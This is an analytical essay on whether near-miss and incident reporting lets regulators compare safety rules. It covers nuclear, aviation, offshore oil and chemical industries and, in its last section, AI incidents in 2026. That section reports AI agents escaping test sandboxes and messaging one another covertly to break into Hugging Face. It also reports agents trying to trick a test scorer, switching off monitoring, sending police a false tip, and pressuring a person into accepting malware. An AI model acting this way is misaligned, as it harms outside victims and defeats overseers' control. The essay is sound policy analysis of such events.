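Few industries have models as detailed as those for nuclear plants, and many have relied on a simple ratio instead. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

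Critics object that Heinrich's original records have disappeared, so nobody can check his figures. His claim was also narrower than that of many of his followers, since his ratio described similar accidents happening to the same person. The narrower claim is quite plausible. If a wet floor causes many harmless slips, someone will eventually break a hip on it, and drying the floor prevents both.

The triangle is misleading when large and small accidents have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Managers had taken the refinery's low injury rate as evidence that it was safe. But an injury rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts, while the explosion began when workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, after seven years without an injury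 serious enough to keep someone off work.

Near-misses can still warn of a disaster when they involve the same hazard. At Texas City, the stack that released the vapour in 2005 had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade. A manager who tracked those releases would have had a much better warning than the injury rate gave.

Even closely related events don't always rise and fall together. Lytx's *statistics for fleet managers from 2026 road safety report* (2026) uses data from vehicles the company monitors for its customers. In 2025, near-collisions fell by 23%, while collisions per vehicle rose by 4%. Minor collisions increased by 16%, but severe ones became less common. A fleet manager who used near-collisions to predict collisions, or minor collisions to predict severe ones, would have been wrong about the direction of change. One company's figures for a single year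 don't rule out the triangle over longer periods, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio.

### Why near-misses can be reassuring

Regulators might collect good data on near-misses and still draw the wrong lesson. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to judge a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near-miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and differently after a failure, even though only luck had prevented the near-miss from becoming a failure.

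In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In material published with the article, Dillon and Tinsley describe one experiment that gave everyone the same data on failures but told only some participants about earlier near-misses. Participants who knew about the near-misses made riskier choices. They seem to have felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which suggests that they hadn't simply concluded that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

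A harmless near-miss is some evidence that near-misses are less likely to lead to disaster. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that one near-miss in 10 leads to disaster or that one in 1,000 does. The manager's confidence in the one-in-10 figure should fall from 50% to 47% after one harmless near-miss, and to 26% after ten. But each near-miss is also evidence that near-misses happen often, and the risk of disaster is the rate of near-misses multiplied by the probability that one leads to disaster. Someone who feels much safer after one lucky escape has probably overlooked the evidence about the rate.

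How people interpret a near-miss also matters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil rigs. People took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The first interpretation seems more common. According to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, people are much more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming.

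But near-misses don't always make people complacent. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but hit North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for signs that the false alarm had made people less willing to evacuate for Fran, and found none.

Organisations, like individuals, can mistake near-misses for successes. Foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights that NASA counted as successes, before a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The accident investigators blamed a safety culture in which cost and schedule took priority, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

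Airlines have a better record, but they too seem to overlook some warnings. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. A government reviewing a neighbour's results could likewise learn only from the incidents that look frightening.

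### What a single event can teach

So far, near-misses have served as a larger sample for estimating a rate. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz instead asked how organisations learn when they have almost no past examples. One way is to study a single event in great detail and from several points of view. Another is to imagine how else it could have turned out and treat those other outcomes as part of the organisation's experience.

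"Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" points out that a near-miss is ambiguous. When two aircraft nearly collide, an airline can conclude either that its flights are in danger or that its pilots know how to avoid a collision. The paper also warns that people in an organisation can agree on an interpretation and still be wrong.

Studying one event closely works best for discovering how a failure could happen. Engineers learned from Davis-Besse that a small leak could eat most of the way through a reactor's lid over several years, and they didn't need to know the exact probability of a disaster to learn this. Similarly, one near-miss under rule B could reveal a route to catastrophe that rule A blocks. That would be a good reason to amend B, but it wouldn't prove that A is safer overall, since A may leave open other routes that nobody has noticed.

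Hindsight makes this kind of learning look easier than it is. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, points out that both experts and laypeople can name the precursors of famous accidents afterwards, and wishes people could identify them in advance. Before an accident, the important warning is usually one of many unusual events, most of which don't lead to an accident.

### When regulators can rely on them

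Regulators who want to compare rules by their near-misses need to agree on a common definition of a near-miss before they see the results. Even the NRC's definition varies from plant to plant. In 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million, but the NRC did not count it as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for such events is 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant scored only 4 in a million but did count. The NRC has technical reasons for these thresholds, but anyone comparing the two plants by their number of precursors would be misled.

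The near-misses must also be events that could have led to the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent, and most such catastrophes must follow a near-miss. Suppose half the risk under rule A comes from failures that no near-miss precedes. If rule B halves the near-misses and leaves those sudden failures unchanged, it reduces the total risk by only a quarter. Regulators can't measure the share of sudden failures by counting near-misses, so they need to understand how the technology fails.

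Differences in reporting and in conditional probability must be small compared with the difference in the counts. Suppose regulators receive 10 reports a year under A and 5 under B. B is still safer if its near-misses are one and a half times as dangerous as A's, or if companies report 60% of near-misses under B and 90% under A. But if both are true, the estimated rates are 0.0111 catastrophes a year under A and 0.0125 under B, and A is safer. Two modest errors in the same direction can reverse a twofold difference, so a regulator should give much more weight to a tenfold one.

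Finally, the technology must change slowly enough that old near-misses stay relevant. In a 1996 draft report on precursors from 1982 and 1983, the NRC noted that later changes to plants might have made such events much less likely, or even impossible. Frontier AI models change within months. With 25 states under each rule, enough near-misses might accumulate in that time, but with only one state under each, the comparison would mostly involve models that companies had already withdrawn.

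## Have hazardous industries learned without waiting for disasters?

Experimentalists propose a way to learn about rare disasters that does not depend on counting near-misses. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) argues that in many modern industries neither regulators nor companies know the risks, although regulators have traditionally worried about companies that know the risks and hide them. When several firms design parts of one product, each can do its own job well and still help to create a danger. For example, General Motors bought airbags that worked as intended on their own, but faulty ignition switches turned them off just as cars crashed.

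Historical failure rates don't help much with such dangers. The Gulf of Mexico had about 50,000 offshore wells when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, but only 41 were high-temperature, high-pressure wells like the one it was drilling. One blowout could therefore mean a rate of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 41, and the failure records lack the geological details that would help an analyst choose between them.

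Sabel and colleagues want regulation to have two parts. First, companies search for hazards before they start work and give the regulator a plan that sets out the risks, the safeguards, and the tests that will show whether the safeguards work. Second, because every search misses something, companies report events that could have led to a catastrophe. They trace each event to its root cause, warn others who may face the same hazard, and correct both their current operations and their next designs. Companies and regulators can then revise their rules before a disaster happens.

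An American study suggests that requiring companies to plan isn't enough. Massachusetts and 13 other states made factories plan how to reduce toxic pollution. The economist Lori Bennear found that these laws cut toxic releases by 30%, but only for the first six years. Sabel and colleagues conclude that planning doesn't lead to continuous improvement unless companies must also carry out their plans and report the results. Alternatively, the factories may have run out of cheap improvements. Bennear could compare states by their results because factories release chemicals every year.

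Event reporting is used for a different purpose from that kind of comparison, which is meant to show whether rule A or rule B has the lower rate of catastrophe. When a valve sticks, investigators want to know why it stuck and which other plants have one like it. A single report can be enough to get that type of valve replaced at every plant, whichever rule each plant is under.

A good reporting system can make rules harder to compare. Suppose plants under rule A discover ten dangerous faults a year, plants under rule B discover five, and they tell one another about all of them. Every plant then fixes all fifteen, and the two groups become equally safe. An observer who looked only at accidents would see no difference between the rules, although A's plants had found twice as many faults.

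| System | Who reports, and to whom | Protection | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Plant operators must report dangerous events to the regulator | Little, and most reports are public | The NRC evaluates the report and alerts other operators |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nuclear companies share their performance with one another | The companies keep discussions from the public | Other companies review the plant and press it to improve |
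| US Aviation Safety Action Program | Airline employees report their own deviations to a joint committee | Lenient treatment | The committee agrees on a correction, and the airline looks for patterns |
| Norwegian well-incident groups | Oil companies and drilling contractors share incidents voluntarily | Each company decides how much to make public | The group publishes a case study, but nobody has to act on it |

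### Nuclear plants and their peers

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant. Peer reviews also check how plants have responded to the NRC's alerts, so an operator who ignores a warning has to explain this to people who run similar reactors.

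Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. Etienne (2015) reports in *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation* that Rees considered INPO remarkably successful. Rees credited its authority over its members and the norms they shared more than its secrecy.

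INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every American nuclear company joined, leaving no plants without peer review for comparison. The leak at Davis-Besse continued for years despite compulsory reporting and peer review.

Sabel and colleagues nonetheless take nuclear power's record as evidence against the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex and tightly connected systems will inevitably have catastrophic accidents. They note that Russian plants have become far safer since Chernobyl, largely because Russian operators worked with foreign ones. They blame the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima on a failure to design for a tsunami rather than on the plant's complexity. This reply is reasonable, but it also shows a limit of event reporting, because operators can learn little about tsunamis from a plant's everyday faults.

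Operators can also dismiss warnings from abroad. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a common response to a nuclear accident in another country is "we don't build our reactors that way". France's nuclear regulator, ASN, tries to prevent similar complacency at home. According to its *Annual report 2024*, it checks that an operator has analysed each significant event properly, taken steps to prevent another, and passed on the lessons. It also uses reports of these events to plan its inspections.

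### Airline employees who report themselves

In 1997, after a series of accidents, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and U.S. airlines began the Aviation Safety Action Program. It covers departures from procedure that senior managers and the FAA would otherwise almost certainly never notice. An employee who reports one can expect lenient treatment. A committee from the airline, the FAA and the employee's union then tries to agree on what to do. If they can't agree, the FAA's member decides. The airline combines these reports with its own audits to look for worrying patterns, and the FAA uses both to monitor the airline.

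The psychologist James Reason recommended three protections for people who report mistakes: no disciplinary action, confidentiality, and having the reports collected by a body with no power to punish. NASA is such a body. It has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976, and it can't take away anyone's licence.

Sabel and colleagues explain how the airline programme works, but they don't measure whether it has prevented accidents. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. The programme may have contributed, but aircraft, warning systems and pilot training also changed after 1997. Airlines choose whether to take part, and the most careful ones may have joined first, so members could have better safety records than non-members even if reporting had no effect.

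That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found in existing records 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in a little over three years. The authorities had evidence of a recurring hazard but had not acted on it in time, which shows that collecting information isn't enough.

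### Two narrow escapes in Norway

Norway's offshore oil safety regulator has been one of the most admired in the world. In 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland* rig capsized in the North Sea, killing 123 people. Norway had not had another rig disaster when Sabel and colleagues were writing 35 years later.

The Petroleum Safety Authority, as the regulator was then called, told companies what their equipment had to achieve instead of prescribing its design. It avoided endorsing particular solutions so that companies would keep looking for better ones. Companies were liable for damage even if they had followed its guidelines. Each year it published indicators of the industry's major risks. In 2006, it surveyed seven operators and found that 18% of the barriers it checked around production wells were impaired. It then added the condition of wells to its yearly report.

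Norway's 35 years without a rig disaster show only that the true rate is probably below about one every 12 years, by the rule of three. Norway also had some luck. In November 2004 the Snorre A platform suffered a gas blowout that could have destroyed it. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, gas entered a well at the Gullfaks C platform. Sabel and colleagues say the incident would have been catastrophic if a favourable wind had not dispersed the gas.

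Statoil, Norway's largest oil company, operated both platforms. Sabel and colleagues found that the two incidents had strikingly similar causes, because in both cases information had not passed properly within the company or between it and its suppliers. After the Snorre A incident, the regulator demanded improvements without helping companies become able to make them. The large companies responded with a series of flawed reforms that apparently caused more confusion and new risks. Sabel and colleagues conclude that the Norwegian system had failed to learn.

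Two incidents are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Investigators who look for poor communication will find some behind almost any accident, and nobody can count the incidents that the lessons of Snorre A may have prevented. Still, the same company came close to disaster twice in six years for similar reasons, under a highly respected regulator, so it clearly did not learn enough from the first investigation.

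Sabel and colleagues think the regulator paid too much attention to individual operators, although contractors and specialist suppliers did much of the work. It also relied heavily on risk calculations made before a project began. These calculations used the failure rates of parts and largely left out mistakes by people and organisations.

The industry learned more from gas leaks, which were common enough to study. Norwegian companies began recording leaks of more than 0.1 kilograms a second in 1996, because leaks above that rate can cause a dangerous buildup of gas. Leaks peaked in 2000 and fell between 2003 and 2008, while the industry and the regulator investigated the causes, but then rose again.

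A later project examined 33 leaks from 2008 to 2012. Equipment failures had caused only 20% of them, while people working on the equipment had caused 60%. Most of those errors began before the work itself, for example when someone prepared a job using an out-of-date drawing. The companies then wrote a joint guide to good practice and a standard questionnaire for investigating leaks. They could therefore correct a cause that counting leaks would not have revealed.

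The industry's association also organised groups to study dangerous incidents in wells. One group published ten detailed cases and asked readers whether they would have made the same mistake. But some companies wouldn't let their managers take part, and no company had to change anything in response. Sabel and colleagues argue that the regulator could make reporting and responding compulsory under its existing powers, though it would have to start supervising the industry as a whole.

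### Why companies keep quiet

Companies don't always report incidents, even when the law requires it. *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) describes a French chemical plant that inspectors praised for its openness and that had gone 15 years without a formal notice or penalty. A device that controlled a chemical reaction failed twice, first because of a power cut and then because of a software fault. Other safeguards limited the release to a little gas. The plant reported the failures to its American parent company but not to the inspectors, although its managers knew the law well. Several employees saw the incidents as proof that the plant's safety system worked.

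Other companies may behave similarly. In Etienne's survey of France's most hazardous chemical plants, only 7.9% of respondents said they would report an incident immediately, while 86.8% said they would first assess it internally and then decide whether to report it. About a third of the plants replied, and they may well have been more open than the rest.

Most recorded incidents would have been hard to hide. The French national database recorded 135 events in the chemical industry in 2006, and Etienne judged that outsiders would very likely have noticed 108 of them. Penalties for not reporting incidents can also be small. A court fined one refinery €2,000 for failing to report an oil spill.

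Regulators and trade associations have tried to make reporting less risky by creating "safe spaces", such as closed meetings where companies can discuss incidents freely. Etienne (2015) found, from about 60 interviews in the French and British chemical and onshore oil industries, that companies feared bad publicity, prosecution and their competitors, and that a safe space rarely protected them from all three.

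An inspector could attend some British meetings if everyone agreed not to reveal who had said what, while at others the inspector was asked to leave before anyone mentioned an incident. One British regulator said he would have to stop the discussion if someone admitted something horrendous. Britain's Health and Safety Executive once collected reports in a form that even its inspectors could not trace to a company. Some of its staff apparently objected because the reports might contain evidence of offences, and the agency eventually ended the project.

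Competition is harder to remove, because a company that has solved a safety problem may not want to share the solution with its rivals. One British safety manager told Etienne, "Just as we are ruthless in safety we have to be ruthless in business." Etienne concluded that safe spaces are usually fragile, and that INPO is an exception no other industry has yet matched.

Evidence from two French regions suggests that pressure from inspectors may do more than secrecy to get incidents reported. The regions had similar numbers of the most hazardous sites, with 48 in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur and 46 in Nord-Pas-de-Calais. The national database recorded 109 incidents in Provence and 147 in Nord from 1996 to 2001, then 739 and 418 from 2002 to 2013. Inspectors in Provence had pressed companies to report more, and a local body published incidents there and named the companies. Etienne thinks the pressure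 increased reporting, although he did not examine other possible causes, such as economic changes. Judged by the later counts alone, Provence would look more dangerous than Nord.

In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) faced the same problem when they studied French nuclear stations whose local monitoring commissions had different budgets. They therefore looked for groups of events that would let them work out at least a minimum effect of monitoring on safety.

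### Has anyone compared the rules?

One of the best comparisons in these industries tested a change in economic regulation. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to compete on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) estimates the effect of reactor sales using difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the reactors that were sold and from 0.9 to 0.7 at the others, the drops would be 0.4 and 0.2. The estimated effect of the sales would then be 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

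Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. She found that the reactors became safer under new owners, even while producing more electricity. Her explanation is that an unsafe plant may have to close for a long time, which loses its owner a lot of money in a competitive market.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with its data and methods. The effect became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

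The result's sensitivity to a few years of data isn't surprising. Suppose 100 reactors average one shutdown a year each, and a change of owner reduces the rate by 20% at half of them. By the standards used earlier, a difference-in-differences study would need about 2,500 shutdowns to detect the effect reliably, which would take more than 13 years of records before the sales and as many after.

Even a clear result would not have shown which safety rules work best, because the NRC regulated all the reactors. In a summary of her research, Hausman (2014) also acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and presumes that her indicators rise and fall with that risk. She says the result might not hold under a weaker regulator, because her explanation depends on the regulator being able to shut down an unsafe plant.

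Comparisons of whole offshore regimes reveal even less about the effect of particular rules. Since the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, Britain has required companies to write a "safety case" for each installation, explaining how they will control its hazards, and to update it every five years. Norway also lets companies choose how to meet its goals, while the United States relied more on detailed rules before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Sabel and colleagues, citing Bennear's 2015 review of all three regimes, write that many scholars consider Norway's regulator a model agency.

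This comparison involves only three countries and a handful of disasters, and the countries differ in their wells, weather, unions and oil companies. Britain changed its rules because of Piper Alpha, so its later record reflects what everyone learned from that disaster as well as the quality of the new rules. Companies under the same rules can also perform very differently. In Norway, the gap between the companies with the most and fewest gas leaks grew in the years before 2015, so a country's average may depend heavily on which companies operate there.

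### What made learning possible

Many of these systems began after a disaster that the industry survived. Nuclear companies founded INPO after Three Mile Island, Britain introduced its safety cases after Piper Alpha, and the American airline programme followed a series of crashes. Sabel and colleagues accept that partial reforms often lead to better ones only after another catastrophe. These industries have learned between disasters, but there is much less evidence that they would have built their reporting systems if no disaster had happened first.

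Once the systems existed, it helped that each industry had many similar units. American companies ordered nearly all of their reactors before the mid-1970s and chose from only a few types, so a fault in one reactor could be a useful warning to the operators of many others. Pilots at different airlines likewise fly the same models of aircraft through the same airports.

Engineers also understand the physics of accidents, such as how a loss of cooling water can damage a reactor or how leaking gas can cause an explosion. This lets them pick out the few reports that matter most and estimate how close a near-miss came to disaster, even though they have seen few disasters.

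Stable designs gave them time to use what they learned. This is awkward for Sabel and colleagues, who recommend event reporting mainly for industries that innovate quickly. Nuclear power, which they consider remarkably safe, has changed slowly, and learning faltered in Norway's faster-changing oil industry. They are encouraged by new Norwegian drilling partnerships, including one that went over 1,000 days without an injury that kept anyone off work. But they warn elsewhere in the paper that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, as the Deepwater Horizon showed.

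A strong regulator mattered even where companies did much of the work themselves. The NRC can close a plant whose owner ignores a warning. Nobody with that power backed Norway's well-incident groups, and companies could ignore their advice.

Finally, companies shared information about incidents more readily when an accident at one could ruin the reputation of all. Chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme in the 1980s, partly to repair their industry's image, but studies have found that it had little effect on their conduct. Europe's chlorine producers, which made similar products, did better for a time. They exchanged information about incidents, and several people told Etienne that this exchange had made their plants safer. According to a French regulator, the exchange broke down in the 1990s after financial investors bought up the companies.

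## Do AI incidents give regulators usable data?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps with little human direction. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the break-in, making it one of the best-documented AI incidents so far. If regulators can't use it to judge their rules, they will struggle to use incidents that are less well documented.

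### Warnings in May, a break-in in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. In the test, ExploitGym, the agents' task was to turn each of 898 real software flaws into a working attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment with no open connection to the internet, but the agents shared one service that supplied software packages.

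In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to 8 May. An agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't access, and it tried to reach the internet through the shared service. It failed, but within a week agents were using the service to leave one another notes. Around 26 May some of them reached the internet this way, and an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

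In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The incident managers did not yet know that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered.

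The next day agents found another way to exchange messages, and they soon reached the internet again through a different weakness. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

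OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one for Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face thinks they wanted the answers. A regulator recording the cause would have to choose between these accounts.

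OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. According to Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

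The company withdrew the test and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. It later blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. It also worked with the maker of the shared service to fix the weaknesses, which should protect other companies that use the same product. This is close to how Sabel and colleagues recommend finding and correcting faults. But to compare rules, a regulator also needs to know how many similar events happened and how many went unreported.

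### Who finds out, and when

Other companies' models have also accessed systems without authorisation. Anadolu Agency reported in July that models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in September. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

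In early September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published evidence of roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face.

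More cases emerged in October. OpenAI disclosed that one agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and that another had made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website marked as spam. It also disclosed that its model Mythos 5, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, had invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malware. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes both Anthropic cases. It also lists apparent attempts to hack Canada's national archives, which outside researchers could not confidently attribute to any company.

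| Event in 2026 | Date | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days, or 8 until OpenAI named itself |
| Attempts to hack Canada's national archives | 28 May and 9 June | Outside researchers | 16 to 18 weeks |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI | About 16 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | About 12 weeks |

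The quickest announcement came from a victim that could see the damage. Victims and journalists are therefore likely to reveal break-ins sooner than failures inside a company, although a regulator may learn just as much from the internal failures.

OpenAI might well have traced the Hugging Face attack even if the victim had said nothing, since the alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own tool. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have told the public. A spokesperson explained that the attack had security consequences for another company, while the wiki posts had looked like a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. That distinction is a reasonable way for a company to decide what to investigate first, but using it to decide what to publish would leave out many near-misses.

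Late discovery also distorts trends. By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, but far fewer of those were known at the end of June. The smaller number for later months may reflect better behavior by OpenAI's agents, since the company tightened its controls after July. It may also reflect uneven searching, because the company was going through its old records after the attack and nobody outside it knows whether staff searched every month equally well.

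### One incident, or 17,613?

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, the public could see at most about a third of them. This is close to the 30% reporting rate that reversed the ranking of rules A and B in the earlier example. Nobody knows the rate at other companies.

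The number also depends on what counts as an incident. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The episodes included both failed and successful attempts. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests that companies had designed to provoke bad behaviour.

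Regulators also need a denominator, such as the number of runs or hours of agent activity, to turn a count into a rate. Mills's sources said companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Tens of thousands of episodes in hundreds of thousands of runs could mean a rate anywhere from about 1% to 45%, or less than 1% if there were millions of runs. Some of the episodes happened outside testing, so they need a different denominator.

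Companies could probably supply better figures. According to AI News, OpenAI has used a monitoring system to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, and each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1% of the traffic. A developer that can count its runs could report the totals to a regulator, much as Waymo publishes its mileage. A regulator would want separate totals for different run lengths and levels of access, because one run might last a minute and another several days, and an agent with access to a bank's computers is more dangerous than one that edits spreadsheets.

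Even with a good denominator, regulators would have to decide what to count in the numerator. The Hugging Face break-in was one incident involving about 700 agents, and Dubach notes that the daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions. The agents shared tools and assigned one another work, so they did not fail independently. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, 700 would be about 2.3% of them, but if it repeated the test, the number that attacked anyone might be zero or 5,000. The 700 agents are therefore close to a single observation for estimating how often such attacks begin.

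### Which rule failed, and how badly?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, is based in California, where SB 53 had been in force for about six months. OpenAI had also signed the European Union's code of practice. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The best-known incidents of 2026 therefore happened at companies under largely the same rules, with no similar companies under different rules to compare them with.

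The harm also crossed borders, as in the example of North and South. OpenAI's agents wrote to a German wiki and breached an Australian government website, so regulators could learn little about Australia's own AI rules by counting attacks on Australian websites.

OpenAI chose to let agents share a service and a password, and its staff chose not to stop the test on 27 June. SB 53 leaves such decisions to the company, so these mistakes are better evidence about how OpenAI managed its tests than about whether the law is good. Legislators could still use them to improve the law, for example by requiring staff to halt a test when agents escape from their sandbox.

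Regulators would also have trouble estimating how close the attack came to catastrophe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe incident the company had seen, but that only ranks it above the company's other incidents. Nuclear analysts measure how close a plant came to core damage. AI has no equivalent of core damage that most experts accept, and no tested model of how the safeguards between an incident and a catastrophe can fail.

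An analyst could still try to build an event tree. At Hugging Face, agents changed a private code repository and proposed their changes to the company, which did not adopt them. Suppose one analyst thinks there was a 1 in 20 chance that agents would have tampered with widely used software, a 1 in 10 chance that nobody would have noticed in time, and a 1 in 100 chance that the result would have been catastrophic. The conditional probability of catastrophe is then 1 in 20,000. Another analyst, who puts the same chances at 1 in 5, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, gets 1 in 100. The second estimate is 200 times the first, and the published accounts would not settle the disagreement. By comparison, the NRC's highest estimate for Davis-Besse was about 15 times its lowest.

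### What companies must report

Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
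- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage seems to have been far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth kind could apply. Of the records Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7%, though only on a small scale. But the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, so lawyers could argue over whether that counts as getting around OpenAI's monitoring. They could also argue over whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the company judges before any official does.

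A clearer candidate came in October, when OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, and it also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. California therefore requires reports of some near-misses, but mainly those that involve deception. A developer may not have to report an agent that openly breaks into a company without hurting anyone.

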